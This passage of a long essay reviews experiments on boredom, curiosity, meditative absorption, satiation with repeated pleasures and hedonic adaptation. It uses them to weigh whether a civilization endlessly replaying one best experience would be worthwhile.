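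Antonova and colleagues measured how strongly people blinked at 36 loud bursts of noise. They compared 12 people who had never meditated, 12 moderate practitioners and 12 intensive ones, who had averaged more than an hour of practice a day. The intensive practitioners' blinks weakened a little over half as fast as those of the non-meditators. The moderate practitioners' blinks, however, weakened faster than the non-meditators' in the first third of the experiment, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

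The researchers call the evidence tentative and the effect modest. When they compared how habituation changed from one block of noises to the next, the intensive practitioners didn't differ significantly from the non-meditators. Perhaps people who habituate slowly are more attracted to intensive meditation. An earlier study tested a single Tibetan Buddhist monk, Matthieu Ricard. His startle response was weaker than other people's from the beginning but didn't noticeably decline over six bursts of noise.

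Even a strong effect would be hard to interpret, because someone who still blinks at the thirty-sixth bang may not be enjoying it. Antonova and colleagues explain that, in Buddhist psychology, rapid habituation makes people discontented because it leaves them wanting new or more intense sensations. A mindful person is supposed to notice that each breath differs slightly from the one before. This is a way of finding novelty in ordinary life, and it would not work on an exact replay, which contains no differences to notice.

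### Measuring absorption

Research on jhana has relied heavily on studies of individual meditators. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013) reports brain scans of one person, whose areas for vision, hearing and language were less active during jhana than during rest. This fits meditators' reports that the outside world dims and inner speech fades. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes scans of one meditator over 27 sessions, which showed brain states that distinguished jhana from ordinary mental activity.

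Yang and colleagues then scanned 20 meditators, who had practised for an average of 17.4 years and about 20,500 hours. Compared with counting backwards or recalling the past week, jhana involved less activity in frontal brain areas associated with planning and inner narrative, and more in areas towards the back of the brain. The scans support the meditators' claim that jhana differs from ordinary thinking, but they don't measure how good it is.

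The states were also brief, with a run through all eight taking about 34 minutes on average, or roughly four minutes per state. The meditators rated qualities such as bliss and equanimity from 1 to 10 afterwards, and the ratings that the researchers describe don't include boredom or a wish to stay. It may even be hard to tell which state someone has reached. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* followed a pilot study in which the same researchers found no clear electrical signature for each jhana, and none of its meditators claimed complete mastery.

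Some advanced meditators report that they can stop being conscious for a time. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, another study of a single person, mentions these voluntary "cessations" and says they lead to lasting insight and clarity. Nobody experiences a cessation, so it can't bore or please anyone. If its value lies in the insight that follows, a permanent cessation would have none of that value.

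Jhana is better evidence that an almost unchanging experience can be good, because meditators describe feeling joy and peace as well as not being bored. Their testimony also counts against Williams's suspicion that a contented immortal must have stopped noticing other possibilities. Meditators lose much of their awareness of other things during jhana, but they regain it afterwards and still value the experience.

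However, these meditators value a state they chose and could leave. Those in Yang and colleagues' study had practised for about 3.2 hours a day on average, so they spent most of their waking lives on other things. Someone who loves three hours of stillness a day might not want twenty-four, and the meditators who use jhana to prepare for insight evidently want more from their lives than jhana.

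## Experiments on boredom and curiosity, and what both are for

Jhana meditators spend years learning to enjoy sitting still while almost nothing happens. Many other people get bored within minutes. Because nearly everyone gets bored, psychologists suspect that boredom is useful. They generally agree that it pushes people to stop what they are doing, but disagree about what causes it.

### What might set boredom off

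In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued that mental effort feels unpleasant because concentrating on one task has an opportunity cost, which is whatever else people could be doing with the same abilities. *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, a summary on an online forum, applies the idea to boredom. A task should feel more boring when something more rewarding is available, even if the task hasn't changed.

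Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turned this idea into a mathematical model that separates boredom from fatigue. In the model, fatigue signals that rest would be useful, because a resting brain can work through what it already knows. Boredom signals that exploring would be useful. The model adds two quantities to get the value of an action:

total value = expected reward + value of information

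The value of information depends on how much a discovery would improve later choices, multiplied by how often those choices will come up.

Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two options. One gives a reward of 1 every round. The other starts at 0 and then rises or falls by 1 each round with equal probability, whether or not anyone chooses it. Its expected reward stays at 0, so someone who cared only about the next round would never try it. But the chance that its reward is above 1 is 25% after two rounds, 31% after four and 46% after a hundred, and anyone who checks and finds it higher can switch. So people stand to lose more by ignoring it as time passes, even though the steady option hasn't gotten worse. Agrawal and colleagues think this is why people become more bored the longer they do the same thing.

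Westgate and Wilson (2018), in *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, trace boredom to problems with attention or meaning. People may struggle to concentrate because a task demands too much or too little of them, or the task may not serve any goal they care about. Either problem should be enough to make them bored. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, people reported more boredom when they found it harder to concentrate and, independently, when an activity meant less to them. In one study, which used a ten-minute simulated air-traffic-control task, people who found the task too easy or too hard were the most bored, whereas frustration rose with difficulty.

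These ratings leave some doubt about cause and effect, because people might call a task meaningless after it has bored them. Experiments that changed a task's meaning are more convincing. People found the same mundane task less boring when it earned money for charity. A lack of information alone can't easily explain this result, since the donation taught them nothing. Agrawal and colleagues could count the donation as part of the reward, but boredom would then depend on more than the value of information.

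Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, propose that boredom makes people pursue new goals when their current one stops being beneficial. They predict that bored people will pay less attention to what they are doing, feel bad and become physically aroused, which readies them to do something else. The arousal prediction has not held up well, because boredom goes with low arousal about as often as with high. Elpidorou (2014), in *The bright side of boredom*, adds that changing activities isn't enough to relieve boredom. The new activity also has to seem satisfying and fit the person's plans, so a trivial change, such as a new shade of pixel, probably wouldn't help.

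### Solved puzzles and pure noise

Theories of curiosity, unlike theories of boredom, explain what attracts people rather than what drives them away. In the 1990s, the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. If so, curiosity about a question should end when the person learns the answer. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and, later, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues suggested that interest depends on the rate of learning, or how quickly someone's predictions improve.

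Suppose a woman practises four tasks every day and records how often she gets the answer wrong.

| Task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle she has already solved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guessing coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An easy new puzzle | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| A hard new puzzle | 50% | 49% | 40% | 20% |

She makes no progress on the solved puzzle because she has nothing left to learn, and none on the coin tosses because they can't be predicted. Her error rate falls by 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5 on the easy puzzle, and by 1, then 9, then 20 on the hard one. If her interest depends on her progress, she will prefer the easy puzzle at first and the hard one by the fourth day. Someone attracted to whatever they predicted worst would keep going back to the coins.

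Interest should therefore be greatest somewhere between the perfectly predictable and the completely random, and that point should shift as a person learns. The sociologist Orrin Klapp similarly held that both too little and too much information cause boredom. Danckert and Gopal (2024) find his theory intriguing but note that researchers have done little to test it directly.

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested a related idea with 42 infants aged seven or eight months. The infants watched a patterned box repeatedly open and close on a screen. In some displays the box always contained a toy, and in others it did only some of the time. Each display ended when the infant looked away for a second, or after a minute.

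The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner who had seen everything so far. They measured surprise in bits. The less probable an event, the more bits it carries. If the toy had appeared four times out of four, the learner would give it a 5/6 chance of appearing next time. Another appearance would carry 0.26 bits, and an empty box would carry 2.58. Infants were least likely to look away from events that carried around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a 42% chance of happening.

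This effect was small and only just statistically significant. It was much larger in a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes at a time. In both experiments, the researchers had to discard about a fifth of the trials because the eye-tracker lost track of the infants' eyes.

The results suggest that infants like moderate surprise, which isn't quite the same as liking to learn. Every toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit of information, close to the infants' favourite level, no matter how many tosses came before. An infant who liked moderate surprise should therefore keep watching, whereas one who liked learning should eventually lose interest. Kidd and colleagues' displays lasted no more than a minute, which is too short to distinguish between the two preferences.

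Some evidence suggests that the preferred level changes with experience. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* notes that children and adults also favour moderate complexity, perhaps because it is the easiest to learn from. Previous studies found that infants prefer more complex patterns as they get older. In a more recent study, *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a picture affected how long older infants looked at it but had no clear effect on younger ones. These findings fit the example of the two puzzles, though the younger infants may not have seen some of the edges. The recent study also found no such effect in toddlers, so the evidence for a steady change with age is mixed.

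### Giving up rewards for information

If information is valuable in itself, or if people treat it that way, they should sometimes accept a smaller reward to get it. Geana and colleagues tested this in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016), whose experiments Agrawal and colleagues describe. Participants saw numbers between 0 and 100, one at a time, and had to predict the next. In one version, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so people could learn roughly what to expect. In another, every number was equally likely. In the third, the experimenters told people each number before they predicted it.

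People reported less boredom when the size of their errors was changing more, a rough sign that they were still learning. In a second experiment, people could switch between the three versions. They would have earned the most by staying with the numbers they already knew, but they spent the most time on the clustered numbers.

This result counts against the idea that people simply maximize their immediate reward, but it doesn't isolate the value of information, because predicting a number is more demanding than repeating one. Westgate and Wilson could say that the easiest version failed to hold people's attention. Comparing the clustered numbers with the random ones avoids that problem but introduces another, since people presumably earned more when the numbers were easier to predict. A cleaner experiment would make every version equally demanding and pay the same amount for each.

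People spent less time on the random numbers than on the clustered ones, even though the random numbers were more varied. Variety alone doesn't seem to hold people's interest, so a civilization that filled its future with random noise would probably bore a human visitor about as much as one that repeated itself. This is close to Yudkowsky's learning test, but the charity experiments fit that test less well, because the donation reduced boredom without adding anything to learn.

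In Geana and colleagues' third experiment, people played a gambling game with two options, knowing which task they would do next. Those who expected a more interesting task rated the game as more boring. People who were more bored also explored more within the game, although nobody could leave it early. Kurzban's theory predicts that a better alternative will make the present task feel worse. Westgate and Wilson might reply that people found it hard to concentrate because they were thinking about what came next.

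Whichever explanation is right, a better possibility made people more bored with an otherwise identical game. This somewhat supports Bernard Williams's suspicion that awareness of other possibilities would make an immortal discontented.

### Alone with an electric shock

In 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show how much people dislike being alone with their thoughts. They gave 55 students a mild electric shock, and 76% said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone, trying to enjoy thinking about whatever they liked. They could press a button to shock themselves again, and 25 did (71% of the men and 26% of the women). Most pressed it once or twice, but one person pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people find it so hard to entertain themselves by thinking that some welcome an unpleasant interruption.

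Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, point out that most of the students never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Each shock probably lasted no more than a second or two, so nearly everyone spent almost the whole time thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues reply in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by their results. Their surprise makes it less likely that they saw only what they hoped to see, but it doesn't explain why someone who hated thinking would interrupt it for only two seconds in a quarter of an hour. The students who shocked themselves also didn't report significantly more boredom than the others.

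Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, suspected that people were curious about the shocks. They ran four experiments with 254 people, adjusting the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. In the first, 70 people could choose between a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. 89% gave themselves at least one shock, and most tried every kind. If they had wanted only a distraction, they should have strongly preferred the weakest.

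In the second experiment, 59 people felt all the shocks beforehand, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity. The share who pressed a button fell to 80%. Eder and colleagues report that this fall was statistically significant, but their calculation seems to treat the first experiment's figure as exact. If we allow for chance in both groups, a fall at least this large would happen about one time in ten even if trying the shocks made no difference. The median number of shocks also rose from 10 to 22, which is hard to explain if people had satisfied their curiosity.

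The third experiment gives better evidence against the distraction theory. It included a button that did nothing, but 30 of 34 people still gave themselves shocks. They pressed the buttons most often in the first few minutes and less often later. Boredom usually grows during a dull task, so it should have led to more presses over time, whereas curiosity tends to fade as people find out what they want to know. In the fourth experiment, some people got help thinking about pleasant things and others about unpleasant ones, but this made no significant difference to how many chose a shock.

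People who gave themselves more shocks reported more boredom in the first experiment, but not in the other three. Boredom might still explain some of the shocks, and thrill-seeking others. Participants had little else to do, so the experiments can't show that people would still choose shocks if they had a good book to read.

Eder and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people passed the time by clicking prank pens. Some pens always gave a shock, some never did, and others might or might not. People clicked the uncertain pens most. This fits Loewenstein's theory better than the learning-rate theory, because people learn almost nothing from testing one pen about how to predict the next. But in Eder and colleagues' own first experiment, participants who had a random-shock button showed no special preference for it, so uncertainty isn't always attractive.

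Havermans and colleagues (2015) used a task more like the replay case, having people watch an 85-second clip of indoor tennis about 42 times in an hour. More than 90% gave themselves electric shocks, with an average of 22 each. Nearly as many people in Eder and colleagues' first experiment pressed a button without having to watch tennis, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much the repetition contributed. In an experiment by Dal Mas and Wittmann (2017), people were willing to pay more for music if it let them avoid boring, repetitive photographs of landscapes. Paying for music is easier to interpret than choosing pain, but neither experiment shows how people would react to repeating something wonderful.

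### Mink in bare cages

Other animals seem to have something like boredom, which suggests it isn't a human peculiarity. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, studied 29 mink that had lived in one of two conditions for about seven months. Sixteen had only a bare wire cage with a nest box. The other 13 also had a tunnel to a second cage, twice as wide, with running water, shelves and toys. The researchers added a new object every month.

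Animals in bare cages often lie around doing nothing, which could mean they are bored, apathetic or depressed. Meagher and Mason distinguished these states by showing mink ten things. Some were unpleasant, such as a puff of air or the glove people used to handle them. Others had no obvious importance to a mink, such as a scented candle, and a few were attractive, such as a moving toothbrush, which mink love to chase. An apathetic mink should take little interest in anything, and one that had lost the ability to feel pleasure should take little interest in the attractive things. A bored mink should be unusually interested in everything.

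The mink from the bare cages approached all three kinds of thing sooner and spent more time touching them overall. They showed no more signs of fear than the others. They also ate more treats, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Mink that spent more time lying awake seemed to take more interest in some of the objects, while those that paced more seemed to take less. Those results weren't significant after the correction either, so pacing may be a poor sign of boredom.

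The difference could also arise because a mink with toys and running water nearby has less reason to investigate a plastic bottle, whatever its mood. Kurzban and colleagues might not see this as a rival explanation, since in their theory boredom depends partly on the value of the alternatives. Westgate and Wilson would want to know whether the mink in bare cages had trouble paying attention or lacked worthwhile goals, which is much harder to find out from an animal.

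Novelty may also be only part of what the bare cages lacked. The other mink had new toys, more space, and water to wade in, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The recent review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* cites the boredom result among other evidence that richer cages improve mink welfare. It also calls for research on whether all mink benefit equally.

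Meagher and Mason don't claim to know whether a mink's boredom feels like a person's, but their results suggest that an animal can seek stimulation, even unpleasant stimulation, without any theory about what makes a life worthwhile. The human dislike of monotony may therefore have origins much older than human culture, though a study of one species can't show how old they are or whether mink and humans inherited them from the same ancestor.

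### What a useful feeling leaves open

Boredom could help an animal with a short life and changing surroundings, since a mink that ignored everything new might miss food. But none of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether boredom or curiosity made them better off. In the laboratory, people often gave up rewards or hurt themselves, so any benefit must come mainly in ordinary life, where what they discover is more likely to be useful later.

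In Agrawal and colleagues' model, information has no value to a replaying civilization that already knows the best experience and lives in a world that can't change. Boredom there would be a false alarm. Under Westgate and Wilson's theory, the civilization's members would also have no reason to be bored, as long as they remained absorbed in something they cared about.

But what counts as a reward is an assumption of the model, and experiments can show which rewards people pursue without showing which are worth pursuing. Someone who thinks a varied life is good in itself could include variety in the expected reward, and the replaying civilization would then be missing something even if it had nothing left to learn.

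It is hard to tell whether people want information for its own sake. Geana and colleagues suggest that people may have come to value information apart from any immediate reward because it is so important for learning. The prank pens fit this idea, but people may click them only out of a habit that usually leads to something useful. A better test would use people who knew the answer was useless, had time to think, and could still choose whether to click.

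## Experiments on repeated pleasures

Many boredom experiments repeat things that nobody much wanted, such as number-guessing tasks or a clip of indoor tennis. Other experiments repeat something people like and ask them each time how much they enjoyed it. The ratings usually fall. Satiation is this fall in enjoyment over minutes to weeks, as distinct from adaptation to lasting changes over months or years.

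In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) played people a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. The listeners enjoyed it at first, but distinctly less after the sixth play.

Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025), in *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive*, showed 104 people the two pleasant and two unpleasant pictures that each person had reacted to most strongly. Each picture appeared ten times for five seconds, and after every showing people rated the strength of their feeling on a scale that ran up to 30. Ratings for pleasant pictures started at about 20 and fell by 0.63 points per repeat, a drop of more than a quarter by the tenth showing. Ratings for unpleasant pictures started at about 25 and fell by 0.45 points per repeat, a drop of about a sixth. A second experiment, with over 200 people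 and with methods and predictions registered in advance, also found that feelings faded faster for pleasant pictures. Most earlier comparisons of this kind found no reliable difference, but they used very small groups. The difference may depend on anxiety, since people in the first experiment with few symptoms of anxiety got used to both kinds of picture at similar rates.

Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, review the research and conclude that repetition typically reduces enjoyment. But this typical pattern can hide large differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) distinguishes people whose enjoyment drops early from those whose enjoyment falls steadily and those whose enjoyment hardly falls. Someone's pattern for one thing helps predict their pattern for another, so the differences aren't just random.

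### What people get tired of

In 1981, Rolls and colleagues tested whether eating a food reduces people's liking for that food in particular, beyond the general effect of a full stomach. People tasted and rated several foods, ate as much as they wanted of one, and then rated them all again. Their liking fell much more for the food they had eaten than for the others. Later experiments found that liking also falls for foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell as the eaten food. In 1984, Rolls and colleagues found that adding variety to a four-course meal made people eat over 40% more.

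Redden (2015) argues in *Desire over Time* that satiation is largely not physiological. Liking for a food can drop within a couple of minutes, which is too fast for digestion to be the cause, and a new food can make someone salivate again straight after a large meal. The number of calories makes little difference to satiation. People also satiate on things they don't eat. In one experiment in *Touch Satiety*, people found the same stroking less and less pleasant over 50 minutes.

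Memory seems to be part of the explanation. Redden reports that people with amnesia satiate less, and that imagining eating a food can make people tire of it. A replaying civilization that erased its memories after each run might therefore avoid boredom and also keep more of its enjoyment.

How people classify an experience also affects how quickly they tire of it. In *Reducing Satiation*, Redden (2008) gave people jelly beans labelled either by flavour, such as cherry or orange, or simply as jelly beans. Everyone ate the same assortment, but people who saw the flavour names tired of it more slowly, apparently because the names drew their attention to the differences. In a later experiment by Redden and Galak, people looked at one beach photograph for five minutes and then marked on a scale how often they had seen it. Those given a scale that made their answer look high enjoyed the photograph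 less the next time.

These results make it hard to base a similarity measure on how quickly people tire of things, because the jelly beans were equally alike under either label. A civilization that wanted to slow satiation could change only the labels, which is even easier than recolouring the pixels.

More difference isn't always better, either. Lasaleta and Redden propose in *When promoting similarity slows satiation* that things can differ so much that people stop seeing them as part of one experience. For example, remembering blues music might help a person who is tired of jazz, but remembering yesterday's soup may not.

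In *Variety Amnesia*, Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) found that people who had tired of something could recover some of their enjoyment just by recalling the other things of that kind they had consumed. People don't usually do this unprompted. The remedy requires a varied past, so it wouldn't help an inhabitant of the replay who had only had one experience.

### Breaks

A simpler remedy is to take a break. Nelson and Meyvis (2008), in *Interrupted Consumption*, report six studies in which breaks made pleasant things, such as songs and sessions in a massage chair, more pleasant. Breaks also made unpleasant noises more irritating. They argue that people get used to both kinds of experience, and that a break partly undoes this. People chose to avoid breaks from pleasant things and to take them from unpleasant ones, which is the opposite of what would have helped them.

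Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) found in *Enhancing the Television‐Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* that advertisements made television programmes more enjoyable, whether or not the advertisements were any good. The benefit disappeared for programmes that didn't lose their appeal as they went on, and for viewers who were less likely to get used to things. This supports the explanation that breaks restore enjoyment lost as viewers get used to a programme.

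In *Is variety the spice of life* (2011), Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein compared the effects of breaks and variety. They asked 106 people to choose their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some heard their top choice nine times, and others heard a mixture of all three. When the songs played back to back, people preferred the mixture. With a minute between songs, they preferred hearing their favourite nine times, and their enjoyment of it no longer fell significantly. It made no meaningful difference whether they spent the minute solving anagrams or watching a progress bar, so the break didn't have to be interesting.

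This is fairly good evidence that a short gap can substitute for variety. But averaged over all the groups, people with gaps enjoyed the session less than people without them. In another of the experiments, with beach photographs, average enjoyment fell from 1.67 with no gap to −0.19 with 90-second gaps, on a scale from −4 to 4. So a gap can make repetition compare better with variety and still make the session less enjoyable overall. This lower enjoyment is harder to reconcile with Nelson and Meyvis's results, though people may simply have disliked waiting so often.

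Longer breaks have given mixed results. Redden describes a study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. Galak and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which people who ate pasta with curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks grew considerably tired of it. Similarly, people who heard the chorus of a favourite song 20 times had regained little of their enjoyment of it three weeks later.

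### Choosing too much variety

Variety doesn't always make people happier, and people who choose plenty of it often don't enjoy what they get. In 1990, Itamar Simonson found that people who picked three snacks at once for three later occasions chose more variety than people who picked each snack just before eating it. Psychologists call this the diversification bias. Read and Loewenstein (1995) explained it partly by "time contraction", people's tendency to imagine a week between snacks as if it were a few minutes. Reminding people of the interval reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

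The name implies that the later choices are better, and Read and colleagues tested this in *Which Is Better* (2001). People chose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. They liked the less varied sets most, but were more likely to pick a varied set when they chose both tracks together.

Galak and colleagues found that the bias depends on spacing. With no gap between pieces of music or photographs, people wanted about as much variety as they had predicted. With gaps, they wanted less. In the photograph experiment with gaps, people who chose in advance also enjoyed the slideshow less than people who chose as they went along. Their average enjoyment was 1.4 points lower, although they had picked only slightly more variety (an average of 9.6 different photographs instead of 9.1). The difference in variety probably doesn't explain all of the difference in enjoyment, and choosing as they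 went along may have helped people in some other way.

Ratner and colleagues found that people switch to songs they like less even when they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. Tiring of the favourite doesn't seem to explain this. According to Brown and Feinberg's *How Variety Alters Experience* (2004), Ratner and colleagues reported that participants had not become satiated with their top-ranked songs. The experiments also didn't support the explanation that people switch because a worse song makes the favourite sound better afterwards. However, people remembered varied sequences more favourably, although they had enjoyed them less at the time.

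Switching to a worse song may therefore not be a mistake. Ratner and colleagues judge the choices by how much people enjoyed each song as it played. Someone who cares about an evening as a whole could rely on the memory of it instead, and say that the varied evening was better even though its moments were slightly worse. This is much like the disagreement over additive value, but about a single evening. A defender of the replay can answer that the memory is misleading, and that the same bias makes a varied future look better than it would be to live through.

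In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) asked whether people also underrate repeating a whole experience. He ran seven studies with 3,356 people. In three of them, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, and others did it again. The predictions were too low in all three studies, even when enjoyment did fall. According to a summary from Chicago Booth, O'Brien's business school, visitors who went round the exhibit twice enjoyed both visits equally. In another study, people watched a virtual walking tour of a city. When offered the same tour again or a tour of a new city, 92% chose the new city, and most were willing to give up some of their payment, about 12% on average, to avoid the repeat.

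These results are the strongest support for repetition here, but O'Brien's explanation makes them less useful for defending the replay. He found that people underrated repeats more when the experience was complex, and that they enjoyed repeats because they noticed things they had missed, so the second museum visit was partly new. An exact replay adds nothing to the previous run, so people might be right to expect little from it.

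People also make the opposite error. *Anticipating Adaptation to Products* (2008) reports that consumers often fail to foresee how quickly they will tire of what they buy, because it doesn't occur to them to think about it. Kahneman and Snell, however, found in 1992 that people expected to like an unfamiliar yogurt less after eating it daily for a week, but came to like it more. We therefore can't assume that people's dread of repetition is always exaggerated.

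### Can a well-spaced pleasure last forever?

Fischer's argument requires only that repeatable pleasures, such as good meals and music, stay attractive when they come at reasonable intervals. The macaroni study fits this claim and the curry study doesn't, but a difference between two dishes is weak evidence about whether such pleasures would last through an immortal life. It would help to know how much enjoyment returns during each break.

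Suppose someone's enjoyment of a dish starts at 10, each serving takes away 2 points, and half of everything lost so far returns before the next serving. Successive servings then start at 10, 9, 8.5 and 8.25, and the level settles at 8. If only a tenth of the loss returned each time, nothing would be left by the ninth serving. So a pleasure can last indefinitely without ever fully recovering, provided the breaks are long enough.

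Now suppose that each serving also permanently removes a hundredth of a point. Five weekly servings would remove about 0.05 points, far too little for an experiment to detect, but the remaining 8 points would be gone after 800 weeks, or about 15 years. Studies that last a few weeks can't distinguish a pleasure that lasts forever from one that wears out in 15 years, so they can't show whether any pleasure would last through a life of a billion years.

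The replay has no breaks, so people as they are now would probably tire of it quickly. Its designers could insert blank pauses, since watching a progress bar during a break worked as well as solving anagrams, or they could remove satiation from its inhabitants. Redden suggests that satiation was useful to our ancestors because it drew their attention to changes around them, made them eat a range of nutrients and stopped them from overeating. A civilization that had solved those problems could do without it.

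A mind without satiation would give the same rating on every trial. But the ratings measure enjoyment, and people don't always judge an activity's worth by how much they enjoy it. A father reading the same bedtime story for the hundredth time might rate it 2 out of 10 and still think the evening well spent. A rating of 10 on the billionth run also wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the civilization has missed almost everything worth having. These experiments also test only small pleasures. Nobody knows whether enjoyment of a great love or a great discovery would change with repetition as enjoyment of a jelly bean does, and experiments like these can't test it because neither can be repeated 15 times in an afternoon.

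The people whose enjoyment hardly falls with repetition are perhaps the closest real counterparts to the replay's inhabitants, at least for the length of an experiment. It would be worth asking them whether they object to the replay case. If they objected as much as everyone else does, the objection would be hard to dismiss as a fear of boredom.

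## Surveys of happiness over time and of the lives people want

Hedonic adaptation is the return of reported happiness towards its earlier level in the months or years after a lasting change, such as a marriage or an injury. It is slower than tiring of a song, which can happen within an afternoon. Psychologists use the term "hedonic treadmill" for the idea that people adapt completely to everything. If they did, no permanent improvement would keep them happier for long, and people like us would soon find even a perpetual best moment ordinary. In 1990, Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a version in which emotions depend on how fast circumstances are changing, much like the mood of the toy agent in *Against Against Boredom*.

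### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill comes from a small study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people paralysed in recent accidents, and 22 people with neither experience. All of them answered on scales from 0 to 5.

| Average rating | Lottery winners | Comparison group | Accident victims |
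|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in the past | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Happiness now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Expected future happiness | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Pleasure in everyday activities | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners weren't significantly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Brickman and colleagues suggested that ordinary pleasures seemed dull next to the win. The replaying civilization wouldn't have this problem, because it has no ordinary pleasures to compare with its best moment.

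Popular accounts often claim far more than Brickman and colleagues found. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites their study to argue that a lottery win can't buy happiness. The accident victims rated their present happiness more than a full point lower than the winners did, though other accounts say the two groups were equally happy. The victims' average was still slightly above the middle of the scale, so they were less unhappy than one might expect.

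The study was also too small to show that winning makes no difference to happiness. With 22 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ, and about two-thirds fall within one of the average. If winning raised happiness by 0.37 standard deviations, a study of this size would miss the effect about three times in four. Brickman and colleagues also interviewed people only once, so they had to rely on people's memories of how happy they had been before. The accident victims remembered being much happier than the comparison group did, perhaps because the accident had made their old lives look better.

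### Following the same people for years

Panel studies ask the same people about their lives every year, so they don't rely on people remembering how they felt in earlier years. In 2003, Richard Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. People who married became about a quarter of a point more satisfied, but within a couple of years their average satisfaction had returned to its earlier level. Widowed people took about eight years to get close to their earlier level.

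Individuals varied widely around these averages. People who reacted strongly to marriage or widowhood were often still far from their starting point years later, and some moved in the opposite direction from the one adaptation predicts. An event may also still matter after people return to their starting point. In 2012, Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Lucas compared married people in a British panel with similar people who stayed single. The single people became less satisfied over time, so the married people seemed more satisfied than they would have been if they had stayed single, even though they were no more satisfied than before they married.

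Unemployment has a longer effect. Lucas and colleagues found in 2004 that people who lost their jobs only partly recovered their earlier satisfaction on average, even after they found work again. Disability may be worse still. In 2007, Lucas studied 679 Germans and 272 Britons who had become disabled. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability, and recovered little over the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed British panel data in 2008 and estimated that people regained about 30% of the loss after a severe disability and 50% after a moderate one. Estimates of how much people adapt therefore differ even within one country, but none of these comes close to a full recovery.

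Lotteries give better evidence about causes because chance decides who wins. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had won less or nothing, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking with time. Each $100,000 raised satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, winning a million dollars would move a person of average satisfaction above about 64% of the population.

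Earlier lottery studies disagreed with each other, partly because their prizes or samples were small. Peter Kuhn and colleagues found in 2011 that winners in the Dutch Postcode Lottery, who received €12,500 per ticket, were no happier six months later. The Swedish estimate implies that such a prize would raise satisfaction by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect. But Jonathan Gardner and Oswald reported in 2007 that 137 Britons with medium-sized wins had clearly better mental health after two years. That effect is surprisingly large compared with the Swedish one, and small studies are more likely to produce such results by chance.

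Lindqvist and colleagues found that lottery wins had significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health than on life satisfaction. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, people rated how happy they were from 0 to 10, and separately said how satisfied they were with their lives nowadays and answered questions about anxiety, sleep and concentration. Winners were especially pleased with their finances. A winner may remember that she has no debts when she reviews her life, but not think about it on most mornings. A 2012 meta-analysis by Maike Luhmann and colleagues, covering 188 publications, likewise found that most major events affect people's judgments of their lives more strongly and consistently than their feelings.

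So people do adapt, but usually only partly, and the amount varies a great deal from one event to another. The evidence rules out a treadmill that returns everybody to the same level whatever happens. We can learn less from it about the replay, because a lasting change in circumstances isn't the repetition of one experience. A lottery winner can spend the money on something different each year, and a married couple don't relive their wedding. These studies show that a good circumstance can go on mattering for more than a decade while the person's days keep changing.

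### What an eight means

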